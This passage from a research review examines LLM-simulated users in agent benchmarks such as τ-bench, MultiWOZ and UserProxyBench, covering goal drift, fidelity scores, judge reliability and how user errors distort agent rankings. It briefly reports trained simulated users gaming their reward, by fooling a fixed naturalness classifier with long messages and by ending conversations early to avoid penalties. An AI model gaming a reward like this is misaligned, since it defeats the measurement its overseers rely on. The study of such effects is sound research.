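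On each turn, one model call updates the stack and a separate call writes the reply. The first call can change the stack only through a few operations. PUSH puts a new item on top, such as a question the user has to answer first. POP removes the top item. MODIFY rewrites a task when the agent's latest message triggers one of its fallbacks. WAIT leaves the stack unchanged.

In one retail goal, Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from an order. The new keyboard must be clicky and full-size and have an RGB backlight, and the new thermostat must work with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If no keyboard meets all the conditions, he will accept one without a backlight. A conversation might go like this.

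The stack starts with a single task, the double exchange. The agent's greeting requires no change, so the first call returns WAIT, and the second call generates a message with both requests. The agent then asks for a name and postcode. PUSH puts "give name and postcode" above the exchange, and Rossi answers.

The agent finds the order and reports that there is no full-size, clicky keyboard with a backlight. POP removes the question about name and postcode, since Rossi has answered it. The fallback now applies, so MODIFY rewrites the exchange to make the backlight optional and copies the thermostat request unchanged. Rossi says he'll take a keyboard without a backlight and still wants the thermostat.

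The agent reads back both replacements and asks Rossi to confirm. PUSH adds "confirm the exchange", and Rossi confirms. He can't leave yet, because the exchange is still on the stack. Under ARGUS's rules, the model can remove a main task only when the agent reports having done it. It can write the stop marker only when no tasks remain or the agent transfers the customer to a human. When the agent reports that the exchange has gone through, two POPs clear the stack and Rossi says goodbye. These rules would have kept the retail customer in the τ²-bench audit from hanging up while confirming an order change.

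The stack can still contain errors because a language model chooses the operations. If MODIFY left out the thermostat, the model might detect the omission when writing the reply, since that call also receives the original goal, but no program would check for it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these errors can carry over into the replies. The program also ignores malformed operations instead of prompting the model to try again.

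### Results against the plain user and UGST

To compare simulated users, Zheng and colleagues introduce the Composite Behavioral Score (CBS). A judge model, Qwen3-235B, answers 12 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. The questions fall into four groups: faithfulness to the facts, adherence to policy, completion of the goal, and format. A conversation passes a group only if the judge finds no error in it. The CBS is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates:

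CBS = 4 / (1/S_faith + 1/S_policy + 1/S_goal + 1/S_format).

The CBS is a harmonic mean, so the lowest pass rate affects it most. Pass rates of 95%, 95%, 95% and 35% give a CBS of 66.5%. The CBS also differs from the share of error-free conversations. A user with a pass rate of 80% in every group has a CBS of 80%, but if the errors in each group were independent, only about 41% of its conversations would be error-free.

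Six open-weight models with 8 to 235 billion parameters played the user, and Qwen3-235B also played the agent throughout. The table shows averages over the six user models. The plain user is the standard one from τ²-bench.

| Tasks | CBS, plain | CBS, UGST | CBS, ARGUS | Agent success, plain | Agent success, UGST | Agent success, ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 67.3% | 66.1% | 84.0% | 45.9% | 47.8% | 58.3% |
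| Airline | 68.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 42.5% | 37.1% | 40.2% |
| Telecom | 56.5% | 51.1% | 70.3% | 24.3% | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| MultiWOZ | 82.7% | 72.7% | 83.2% | 55.3% | 57.0% | 61.2% |

ARGUS clearly improved the simulated users in the three τ³-bench domains, including those run on larger models. With Qwen3-235B as the retail user, CBS rose from 73.1% to 91.3%. On MultiWOZ, where simulated users already did well without it, ARGUS brought almost no improvement.

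Zheng and colleagues also tested the three remedies that Yao and colleagues tried in the original τ-bench paper: written reasoning, a check before sending, and a redraft after a failed check. In retail, the remedies averaged between 64.5% and 68.7%, about the same as the plain user. This largely settles a question that Yao and colleagues' samples were too small to answer.

UGST scored below the plain user in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and domain. The retail error rates show where it did worse.

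| Error by the retail user | Plain | UGST | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents information | 16.1% | 25.2% | 11.5% |
| Mixes up items or orders | 3.9% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Confirms something it has no grounds for | 8.0% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Withholds information it has | 3.7% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Violates a constraint | 44.8% | 39.3% | 21.7% |
| Mishandles an if-then rule | 13.7% | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| Misunderstands the goal | 3.9% | 5.8% | 1.1% |
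| Ends the conversation too early | 8.4% | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| Leaves out a request | 18.5% | 20.9% | 10.6% |
| Omits or misspells the stop marker | 11.8% | 14.4% | 1.8% |
| Mixes commands or the agent's role into its reply | 4.3% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| Gets stuck repeating itself | 5.0% | 13.2% | 3.5% |

UGST users broke fewer constraints than plain users, but they invented more information and got stuck far more often. One possible reason is that a tracker that wrongly leaves an objective marked "incomplete" keeps sending the user back to it. Zheng and colleagues blame rewriting the state as free text, which can change its meaning or break its format.

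These results call for some caution, since Zheng and colleagues tested a competing method with their own metric, and Mehri and colleagues' score ignored format. But the two sets of results don't really conflict, because Mehri and colleagues' own figures show that steering helped some models and hurt others. Zheng and colleagues also tried using GPT-5.1 to split the goals for UGST, in case the older GPT-4o was limiting its performance. This helped one of two models in retail and neither in airline.

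UGST was also the most expensive method. With Qwen3-235B as the user, a conversation cost about 0.2 cents for the plain user, 1.2 cents for ARGUS and 2.6 cents for UGST.

Part of ARGUS's advantage comes from better-organized instructions rather than its stack. When Zheng and colleagues gave the plain user the same structured goal and similar rules on the retail tasks, its CBS rose from 65.1% to 78.0% with Qwen3-30B and from 68.1% to 76.1% with Gemma-3-27B. ARGUS reached 85.6% with both models, so the instructions alone closed about 63% of the gap for Qwen and 46% for Gemma. On the airline tasks, they closed just under half the gap for Qwen and none of it for Gemma. Restructuring the goal takes little effort, so benchmark designers could try it first.

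Constraint violations, the largest category in the table, occurred in between 39.3% and 46.6% of conversations with the five older methods, and still occurred in 21.7% with ARGUS, which uses the stack. The category combines errors that hurt the agent, such as accepting an option that the goal rules out, with premature disclosure, which helps the agent.

The judge is also less reliable on this category than on most. Five members of Zheng and colleagues' own team labelled 90 conversations by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement after correcting for chance, the judge's agreement with them was 0.81 overall, 0.60 on constraint violations and 0.50 on if-then rules. The annotators' agreement with each other on if-then rules was only 0.46. The ranking of the methods looks more reliable than the exact rates, since a judge from another company, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agreed on 92% of the pairwise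 comparisons between methods in retail.

### Why a better user doesn't always raise the agent's score

In retail, replacing the plain user with ARGUS raised the same agent's success rate by 12 points, about the size of the correction that the τ²-bench audit implied for gpt-4.1. Fewer critical errors probably explain much of the gain. ARGUS may also help because its instructions include having the user ask whether an action has gone through, which could remind an agent that had forgotten to act.

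On the airline tasks, the CBS rose by 11 points and the agent's success rate fell by two. With 50 tasks and five runs of each, a two-point drop could easily be chance. But if user errors only ever hurt the agent, a large improvement in the user should have raised the agent's success rate somewhat.

A likely explanation is that fidelity removes two kinds of error with opposite effects. Suppose the user makes the task impossible in a fraction c of conversations, and in a fraction g it gives the agent a success that the agent would otherwise have missed. If the agent succeeds with probability s when the user makes no mistakes, then a perfectly faithful user changes the success rate by

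c × s − g.

With the audit's airline figures, c is 0.13 and s is about 0.64, so the first term is about 8 points. Undeserved successes in 8% of conversations would cancel it. They could come from premature disclosure or from a user that settles for whatever the agent offers. They could also come from tasks that should end in a refusal, because a less faithful user gives up, while a faithful one keeps pressing and might talk the agent into breaking the policy.

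The agent's own ability also limits how much ARGUS helps. Zheng and colleagues sorted the 114 retail tasks by difficulty, based on the number of fallbacks in each goal and the number of database changes the agent had to make. With the four Qwen models as users, ARGUS raised the agent's success rate from 47.6% to 66.0% on medium tasks and from 38.2% to 53.2% on hard ones. On the most difficult tasks, the rate rose only from 35.0% to 37.8%, although the user's CBS also improved by ten points. The agent failed most of these tasks whichever user it had. Its low success rate on the airline tasks suggests the same happened there.

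The same breakdown gives some evidence that user errors cluster in hard tasks with UGST but not with the plain user. The plain user's CBS was 70.7% on the easiest tasks and 69.9% on the most difficult, so longer retail goals didn't make it noticeably less faithful. With UGST, the CBS fell from 68.7% to 55.4%, possibly because a longer goal means a longer checklist to rewrite.

### Successes that involve a violation

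Zheng and colleagues also looked at the conversations in which the agent succeeded. Under the five older methods, between 48.1% and 60.6% of these successes involved at least one violation by the simulated user, compared with 33.6% under ARGUS. They call successes with violations illusory and conclude that a high success rate is weak evidence of a simulated user's quality.

That conclusion is sound, but the figures don't mean half the successes were undeserved. Any failure on the 12 checks counts, including a misspelt stop marker at the end of a conversation in which the agent had already succeeded. Zheng and colleagues describe two cases of shortcuts, and in both the agent might well have succeeded anyway.

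In one conversation, the hidden goal tells the user to ask for a hotel in the centre of town, then narrow the choice to expensive ones, and only then ask for the lowest price. The agent finds two expensive hotels, at £147 and £237. The user skips the intermediate step and picks the cheaper one, which is correct. In the other, the user should ask for trains after 05:28 before choosing the one that arrives earliest, but it picks the right train straight from the full list. These shortcuts spared the agent a question or a search, so it is unknown whether the agent would have failed at that step.

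The figures are therefore an upper limit on the share of successes caused by the user's violations. Replaying each conversation from the turn before the violation, with a corrected reply, would estimate this share directly. Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that benchmarks count only conversations in which the user made no errors. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it discards a lot of data and depends on a judge that is least reliable on the conditional rules that often determine the outcome of a task.

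### Training users to keep their goals

Because ARGUS needs two model calls per turn, Zheng and colleagues trained small models to do both jobs. A larger model first generated conversations, and GPT-5.1 checked every stack update and every reply. They trained the small models only on steps that passed all the checks, then used reinforcement learning with the same checks as the reward. An 8-billion-parameter model reached a CBS of 85.8% in retail, compared with 50.3% for the same model as a plain user, and cost about a tenth of a cent per conversation.

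A common way to choose training examples is to keep only conversations in which the agent succeeded. When Zheng and colleagues trained plain 8-billion-parameter users this way, the users' CBS in retail was 62.3% and the agent's success rate was 47.0%. When they instead chose examples in which the user behaved correctly, the CBS rose to 66.8% and the agent's success rate fell to 43.8%. Selecting for the agent's success had taught the users to help the agent. The examples rejected by the second method included some in which the user leaked information early.

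Reinforcement learning made the ARGUS users more faithful and better at following their policies, but their pass rate for completing the goal was 74.9%, below the 80.1% of the best version trained on examples alone. This was mainly because they ended more conversations too early. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a user that loses points for every mistake learns to leave before it can make another. They propose adding a score for the whole conversation to the reward.

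*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, also from October 2026, deals with a different weakness. Chat assistants that play users tend to cover the goal but write long, polished messages that few people would send. Models trained on real users' messages sound right but wander off the task. Researchers at Cornell and Microsoft trained an 8-billion-parameter model, UserLM-2.0, to do both. They started from real chatbot conversations and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

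quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts talking like the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's details that the user conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier labels the user's messages as a real person's. The termination term is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything, and -0.2 if the user ends it too soon.

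When the classifier was fixed, the simulated user learned within 75 training steps to write fewer, much longer messages that fooled it every time. But other detectors recognised 89% of those conversations as artificial. The researchers therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the user's latest conversations.

A conversation counted as valid if the user conveyed at least 80% of its goal, ended it properly, passed the quality check and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt and 80.2% for real users. GPT-5.6 Sol's low figure is mostly due to its style and to conversations it didn't end, since it conveyed about 80% of the goal on average.

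UserLM-2.0 learned from ordinary chats with no tools or database, so its results don't show whether it would refuse store credit or remember a fallback about keyboards. Even in this simpler setting, the share of its conversations that were valid fell from 91% when goals had one detail to 13% when they had seven.

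## Long workflows: drift by number of steps and by the agent's style

Most customers in τ-bench and MultiWOZ want only a few things. In November 2026, Teja and colleagues at Amazon and the Indian Institute of Technology Palakkad published a benchmark whose simulated user has much more to keep track of. Each of its 500 hidden goals is a trip to book, described in about 929 words.

A trip consists of tasks in a fixed order, such as a hotel, then transport, then a restaurant. Each task has one or more methods. For transport, the user might try the train first and a taxi only if every train is full. Each method is a list of steps, which are single requests with exact values, such as the 6 a.m. train and then the 7 a.m. train. Once a step succeeds, the user moves on to the next task. A complete trip takes 11 to 38 steps, including failed ones. The preferred method fails entirely, and the user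 has to switch to another, in zero, one, two or three tasks per workflow, with a quarter of the workflows in each group.

Later tasks also depend on earlier ones. In one sample goal, the taxi from the station must come one hour after the train's booking time or, if the user had to take a taxi instead of the train, two hours after that taxi's booking time. The sightseeing takes place the day after the hotel booking.

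### A scripted environment

Before each conversation, Teja and colleagues choose one path through the workflow, and that path determines which requests will succeed. The agent, Amazon's Nova Pro model, turns each request into a tool call, receives the scripted result and reports it. The user doesn't know the path and learns only what the agent tells it. Because the agent does little except pass requests on, the list of tool calls is effectively a record of what the user asked for.

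In the sample goal, the user wants a hotel room on Monday, or else Tuesday, or else Wednesday, and must ask for one day at a time. If the script has no room until Tuesday, the correct record is a failed call for Monday followed by a successful call for Tuesday. If the user jumps to Friday instead of asking for Tuesday, the second call is wrong, and so are many of the later ones, because the dates of the train, taxis and sightseeing all depend on the hotel date. In an ordinary benchmark, the jump would also spoil a test of how the agent handles several refusals in a row.

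The main measure is the share of workflows that the user follows exactly. The calls must match the script in number, order and every value, so one incorrect time value in a 38-step workflow counts as a failure, as does one extra request at the end.

The script doesn't remove the agent's errors completely. A model judge found the agent's arguments correct 99.67% of the time. If the errors were independent, about 8% of 25-step workflows would contain one. Such errors are too rare to explain the large differences below, but they could matter for the best users, which fail in only 3% to 7% of workflows.

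### What the user writes down

Teja and colleagues compared five prompts for the simulated user. The results below are for Qwen3 235B talking to a terse agent that reports only success or failure.

| Prompt | What it adds at every turn | Workflows followed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing beyond the goal and the conversation | 72.6% |
| Goal reminder | The full goal again, at the end of the prompt | 64.2% |
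| Summary | Free-text notes on past attempts and their outcomes, the current task and the next action | 80.0% |
| State tracking only | A structured list of options tried and options remaining | 35.0% |
| ReUST | A structured list, plus the last outcome and the next action | 93.2% |

State tracking alone did so badly because the record left out whether the last attempt had worked. Suppose the user has five car models to try and the second one is available. The record shows two models tried and three remaining, so the user asks for the third, even though it already has a taxi. This happened in 252 of the 500 workflows, more than three-quarters of the failures. If all 252 had otherwise gone well, the score would have been about 85%. The transcript contained the agent's report of success, but the user apparently relied more on its own incomplete record.

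ReUST (Reasoning + User State Tracking) fills that gap. In one example, the simulated user has just failed to get a 6 a.m. train. It records the failure, moves 6 a.m. from the remaining options to the tried ones, and writes that it should ask for 7 a.m. next. Then it writes its message, which is the only part the agent sees. All of this takes a single model call, whereas UGST needs a second model to keep its checklist.

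The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, which ReUST is named for. The summary prompt also records outcomes and the next action, and it too beat the plain prompt, so writing down what happened may matter more than further deliberation. ReUST's prompt includes a rule, missing from the plain prompt, that the user should try options in order when the goal calls for successive retries. A user that jumps from Monday to Friday breaks this rule, so part of the 20-point gain may come from one additional sentence.

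Teja and colleagues don't explain why repeating the goal made the user worse. The drop of 8.4 points is larger than chance would usually produce with 500 workflows. A likely reason is that the user still had the goal, which was already in its prompt, but had lost track of how much of it was done. The reminder doesn't help with that, and it puts more than 900 words between the agent's latest answer and the user's reply.

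An experiment on a different kind of task fits this explanation. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for up to 400 steps, numbering each record and flagging duplicates. When Serval repeated the rules before every step, the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs and lost count in six of them. Without the repetition, it never lost count. In another test, irrelevant text before each record made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs, but adding an exact statement of the current count prevented this in all 20. These were small tests of a small model with no simulated user, but they also suggest that telling a model its current place in the task helps more than repeating the rules.

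### Why ReUST helps some models and harms another

The gains from ReUST varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, improved from 84.6% to 97.4%. Teja and colleagues report that the average for the two mid-sized models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 81.0% to 93.6%. Qwen3 improved from 72.6% to 93.2%, so Llama, which is less than a third of its size but started well ahead, must have improved from about 89% to 94%.

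Qwen3 32B, the smallest model, fell from 25.2% to 16.8%. Teja and colleagues don't explain the drop. With ReUST, the model got more of the expected values right (74.1% of steps, up from 69.9%), but its score for choosing the right tool fell from 85.0% to 79.4%. Only the tool score counts extra calls as errors, so the model may have kept making requests after it should have stopped, much as the larger one did with state tracking alone.

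A model that writes its own record can also be misled by its own errors. At each turn, ReUST gives the simulated user the record from the previous turn, so a wrong entry can persist. Serval tested something similar by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Weak models make more such mistakes, and writing a record at each turn in ReUST gives them more opportunities to do so.

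Teja and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 label the errors in the failed conversations for Qwen3 235B. Instances of goal drift, such as skipped steps, premature fallbacks and tasks done out of order, fell from 152 with the plain prompt to 22 with ReUST. The number of failed conversations also fell, from 137 to 34, but drift per failed conversation still dropped from about 1.1 instances to 0.65. Mistakes in carrying information from one task to another fell from 16 to 3.

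Nobody checked these labels against human judgement, and one category looks uninformative. The judge found early termination 136 times in the 137 failures with the plain prompt and 34 times in the 34 with ReUST. A user that abandons a task halfway through has arguably also ended too early, so this label may mostly indicate that the workflow failed. The success rates are more reliable because a program computes them by comparing tool calls with the script.

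### The agent's wording

Teja and colleagues then kept the simulated user (again Qwen3 235B), the goals and the scripts the same and changed only how the agent phrased its replies.

| Agent's style | What the agent reports | Plain user | ReUST user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-only | Which task succeeded or failed | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Terse | Success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| History | Every value tried so far with that tool | 82.0% | 90.6% |
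| Suggestive | The details of the attempt and, after a failure, one or two options outside the goal | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Echo | The details of the attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

A 30-point difference from wording alone is larger than the gain from ReUST with the terse agent. It is also very consistent, since 154 of the 186 workflows that failed with the tool-only agent succeeded with the echo agent, and only about four succeeded with the tool-only agent but failed with the echo agent. In one of the 154, the user had five car models to try. With the tool-only agent, it gave up after three and moved on to the restaurant. With the echo agent, which named each model as it failed, the user reached the fourth and got its taxi.

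Teja and colleagues conclude that the agent's replies serve as an external memory. This probably explains some of the results in the table, but not all of them. The history agent provides more memory than the echo agent, yet the user did 11 points worse with it. The user also did ten points worse with the tool-only agent than with the terse one, although the tool-only agent says slightly more. Perhaps "the taxi booking failed" sounds as if the whole task has failed, which would encourage the user to move on, while "failed" alone sounds like a comment on the last request. Long lists of past attempts may distract the user, as a repeated goal does.

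The suggestive agent tries to lead the user astray and offers alternatives after every failure, but the user did only 2.8 points worse with it than with the echo agent. In these workflows, losing track seems to be a much bigger problem than giving in to suggestions.

How often a simulated user drifts therefore depends on both the user and the agent. The mistake is still the user's, since its own requests are in the transcript and a perfect user could work out its place in the workflow from them, however curt the agent was. But a developer who measures a user's error rate with one agent can't assume it will be the same with another.

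This means user errors could change the ranking of agents as well as shrink the gaps between them. In the worst case, the agent loses the task reward every time the user departs from the workflow. An agent that echoes each request and would succeed 75% of the time with a perfect user would then score about 70%, while an agent that uses the tool-only style and would succeed 95% of the time would score about 60%. Many departures are benign, so the distortion in practice should be smaller, but it could still reverse the ranking of two similar agents. The effect of agent style on drift may also help explain why, in the Japanese version of τ-bench, the same simulated user caused more than twice as many failures with one agent as with another.

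An agent that repeats details might deserve some credit, since real customers also benefit from hearing what has just been tried. τ-bench's policies already require the agent to read back the details before it changes anything, which probably protects its simulated users to some extent. Still, a benchmark should score clarity explicitly, and a 30-point bonus for making up for a simulated user's forgetfulness is hard to defend. With ReUST, the gap between the best and worst styles shrank from 30 points to 5.4, and the tool-only agent went from the worst result to the best. Teja and colleagues recommend testing every simulated user against several styles of agent, but they tested the styles with only one user model, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

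### Longer paths and the case against accumulating drift

The more steps a workflow had, the less often the user completed it correctly. The decline was about as steep with ReUST as with the plain prompt, although ReUST did better at every length.

A steady error rate would produce the same curve even if users didn't drift more as a conversation went on. With a 1.3% chance of error at every step, a user would complete about 87% of 11-step workflows and 61% of 38-step ones.

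Some of the study's other figures may reflect a rising error rate. Across the four user models with the plain prompt, the calls were right 100% of the time for hotels and 98.6% for trains, but only 80% to 83% for taxis, restaurants and attractions. In the sample goal, the hotel and train come first. But the later bookings also require the user to work out times and places from earlier results, so the figures don't separate the effect of position from that of difficulty. They also count calls that the user never reached as wrong.

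The main evidence against growing drift comes from *Drift No More?*, in which Dongre and colleagues compared simulated users with GPT-4.1, the reference. Their measure at turn t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next word,

D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) log [q_t(y) / p_t(y)],

where q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a word y and p_t(y) is the reference's. It is zero if the two agree completely, and it grows when the tested model favours words that the reference finds unlikely. The agent's replies were fixed, so differences in its style could not affect the comparison.

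On τ-bench, the average divergence was 5.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.8 for Qwen2 7B and 6.9 for Llama 3.1 70B, and it did not rise steadily over the conversation. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced these averages by 7%, 6% and 12%, respectively. OpenAI's o1 also rated how well each reply aligned with the user's goal and profile, from 1 (completely misaligned) to 5 (perfectly aligned). The average ratings were 2.7 to 2.9 without reminders and 3.3 to 3.4 with them.

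Those ratings were stable but poor. Without reminders, the average reply scored below 3, the score for "partially aligned". In one conversation, a simulated user told not to reveal its date of birth gave it to the agent. The divergence figures are harder to interpret, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama was further from GPT-4.1 than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Dongre and colleagues also claim that something pulls a drifting model back towards its usual level. They tested this by fitting a line to the change from one turn to the next,

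D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t,

where a negative b means that high values tend to fall and low ones to rise. The level at which the expected change is zero is −a/b. All six of their fits gave a negative b. But values that scatter at random around a constant average also give a b of about −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. Three of the six estimates were within 0.05 of −1. The fits are good evidence against steady growth, then, but they don't show a restoring force.

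The fitted levels, about 15 to 20 for the Llama models, appear to come from another task in the same paper, where a model rewrote a passage over eight turns while being asked for style changes that conflicted with its original instructions. Each fit would then use only seven turn-to-turn changes. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.4. Taken literally, this means each deviation from the fitted level would be followed by a larger one in the opposite direction, so the divergence would never settle. This is more likely noise than a real effect. Reminders lowered the fitted level for the 8B model from 20.4 to 17.6, but raised it slightly for the 70B model, from 14.8 to 15.7.

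### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. Dongre and colleagues measure how far the user is from the reference on a given turn, while Teja and colleagues check whether the user has made any mistake by the end. If the risk of a mistake is the same on every turn, the first measure stays flat, but the share of users with no mistakes falls as the number of turns grows.

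The divergence measure can also miss lasting damage. Suppose the user has mistakenly asked for a hotel on Friday, and the agent has booked it. Given the same conversation, GPT-4.1 may well ask for a Friday train on the next turn. If the tested model does the same, the divergence is close to zero, although the workflow has already failed.

The results on reminders point in opposite directions. But Dongre and colleagues reminded the user of its goal only twice, whereas Teja and colleagues repeated a much longer goal on every turn. The tasks also differ in what the user mostly needs to remember. For a τ-bench customer this is what it wants, which a reminder supplies, while the traveller needs to remember what it has already tried.

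How well reminders work may also depend on the model. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, asked seven models to keep improving a research proposal without breaking its fixed constraints. The models could repeat the constraints almost perfectly when asked, even while their proposals violated them. Having the model restate the brief twice along the way reduced the share of non-compliant proposals from 55% to 36% for Qwen3 235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. In a turn-by-turn analysis of two models, Gemini Flash-Lite's compliance dropped at the second turn and then levelled off, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. These results support the idea of a plateau, although the proposals kept getting more complicated.

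In other experiments, error rates did rise. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum and found that accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers put more errors into the earlier answers, the models made more new ones. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect. For a simulated user, the effect matters mainly when an early mistake is benign and makes a critical one more likely later. It can't explain the first mistake, which is enough to fail one of the 500 workflows.

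Serval's ledger showed both patterns in the same conversations. The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, but its errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. The increase came partly from records that the model had last seen 150 or more steps earlier, a gap that cannot occur in a 38-step workflow.

The most direct sign of growing drift in simulated users comes from a model's internal activity. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measured how strongly this activity resembled that of a user rather than an assistant in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The resemblance to a user weakened over the conversation with all four prompts tested. This isn't a measure of goal drift, because a user that starts to behave like an assistant may become too helpful or agreeable but can still remember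 which train to ask for next.

For conversations as long as those in current benchmarks, a roughly constant risk per turn fits most of this evidence, but nobody has tested it properly on simulated users. The workflow benchmark could be used for this because its script gives the correct call at every step. The test would measure how often users with no earlier mistakes go wrong at each step, and compare early and late steps of equal difficulty.

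## One agent with seven simulated users: UserProxyBench

Unlike Teja and colleagues, who kept the simulated user the same and changed the agent's wording, Jain and Sandhu (2026) compared different simulated users in *UserProxyBench*. GPT-5.5 was the agent in every conversation. Seven other models each played the user once on each of 375 τ-bench tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecom, 97 in banking and 50 in airline.

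The table shows each user's fidelity, which measures how well the user kept to its instructions, and the agent's average task reward with that user.

| User model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking | Mean reward | Mean fidelity | User cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.965 | 0.454 | 0.796 | 0.864 | 5.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.880 | 0.851 | 0.947 | 0.458 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 18.4 cents |
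| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.920 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.443 | 0.779 | 0.612 | 2.5 cents |
| Gemma 31B | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.912 | 0.433 | 0.737 | 0.845 | 1.8 cents |
| Gemma 26B | 0.880 | 0.728 | 0.833 | 0.438 | 0.720 | 0.759 | 1.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.800 | 0.719 | 0.947 | 0.412 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.640 | 0.588 | 0.895 | 0.454 | 0.644 | 0.599 | 1.4 cents |

The same agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across the seven simulated users, with a spread of 0.280 in airline and 0.298 in retail. With one attempt per task, even seven identical users would produce some spread, but typically no more than about 0.14 in airline and 0.11 in retail, so chance can't explain the gaps. However, half of the spread in the mean comes from one user, GPT-5.4 mini. Without it, the means range from 0.720 to 0.796, and the airline spread shrinks to 0.120, which could be chance.

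In banking, the choice of user made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 failed more than half of these tasks with every user, so there were fewer successes that a bad user could turn into failures. The agent has to find the bank's rules among 698 documents, and Sierra reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, solved only about 40% of the tasks even when given the right documents.

Other researchers have also found large effects from changing the user. GPT-4o's retail score moved by nearly nine points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on the open model of the same name, tested four agents with three versions of Claude Sonnet as the user, running each τ²-bench task four times. It reports that all four agents scored highest in every domain with the newest version, Sonnet 5.

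The agents didn't all benefit equally. In retail, GLM-4.5-Air rose from 57.0% with Sonnet 4 as the simulated user to 80.7% with Sonnet 5, while INTELLECT-3 rose only from 68.4% to 75.7%. INTELLECT-3 went from 11 points ahead to 5 points behind. Most of the other rankings were more stable, and the order in telecom never changed. Such a reversal matters because published τ²-bench scores often come from different simulated users, and some developers don't say which one they used.

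### Scoring the user

Jain and Sandhu's measure is the User Fidelity Score (UFS), the share of conversations in which the user meets every criterion that applies to it:

UFS = (1/N) Σ_i f_i,

where N is the number of conversations and f_i is 1 if the user passes all the criteria in conversation i and 0 if it fails any of them.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, 2,141 in total. It worked from the hidden goal, the general guidelines for simulated users, the list of the user's tools and one sample conversation, included only to show what situations could arise. Each criterion had to include a quote of the instruction it was based on, concern only the user, and be possible to prove false from a transcript. For John Smith, the telecom customer with no signal, one criterion might be that he gives his phone number only when the agent asks for it, and another that he never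 reports a signal his phone hasn't shown.

GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria before they were used, looking for problems such as duplicates and demands that no user could meet. Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations one criterion at a time, without knowing which model had played the user.

The all-or-nothing rule makes the UFS strict. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a simulated user that passes each one 95% of the time, independently, would have a UFS of only about 0.75. By the same calculation, the lowest and highest scores in the table, 0.599 and 0.864, correspond to passing about 91% and 97% of individual criteria.

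The main weakness is that one model, Opus 4.8, both wrote the criteria and applied them. If it misreads a condition in a hidden goal, it may write a faulty criterion and then grade by the same misreading. GPT-5.6 Sol could catch that error, but none of the checks Jain and Sandhu list looks for missing criteria. The human check was small. One of the two authors read ten tasks from start to finish and reviewed another 50 criteria and grades, which led to two changes in the procedure.

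A grader may also favour models from its own family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models grade outputs against criteria that a program could verify. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the output was their own or came from their own model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this bias towards itself when grading code, but not clearly when grading instruction-following or medical advice. Jain and Sandhu left Opus 4.8 out of the seven users, so it never graded itself, but it did grade Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model. Despite any favouritism, Sonnet 4.6 got one of the lowest fidelity scores in telecom.

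### Goal deviation and premature disclosure

The criteria fall into four groups. Goal deviation means stopping too early, accepting an outcome the hidden goal rules out, or abandoning the goal, so it covers much of goal drift. The other groups are premature disclosure, ungrounded statements such as invented facts, and missed information, where the user withholds an answer or skips an action the agent requested.

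Jain and Sandhu report 134 cases of goal deviation and 480 of premature disclosure. For each user model in each domain, they compared the agent's pass rate in conversations with and without each failure, including only combinations with at least five conversations of each kind. When the simulated user deviated from its goal, the agent's pass rate was 0.515 lower on average. For premature disclosure, the average difference was only −0.043, and the median was slightly positive, at +0.033.

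If the 134 cases are separate conversations, goal deviation reduced the agent's successes by about 134 × 0.515 ≈ 69. That is 2.6% of the 2,618 graded conversations, so the average score would be roughly 2.6 points too low.

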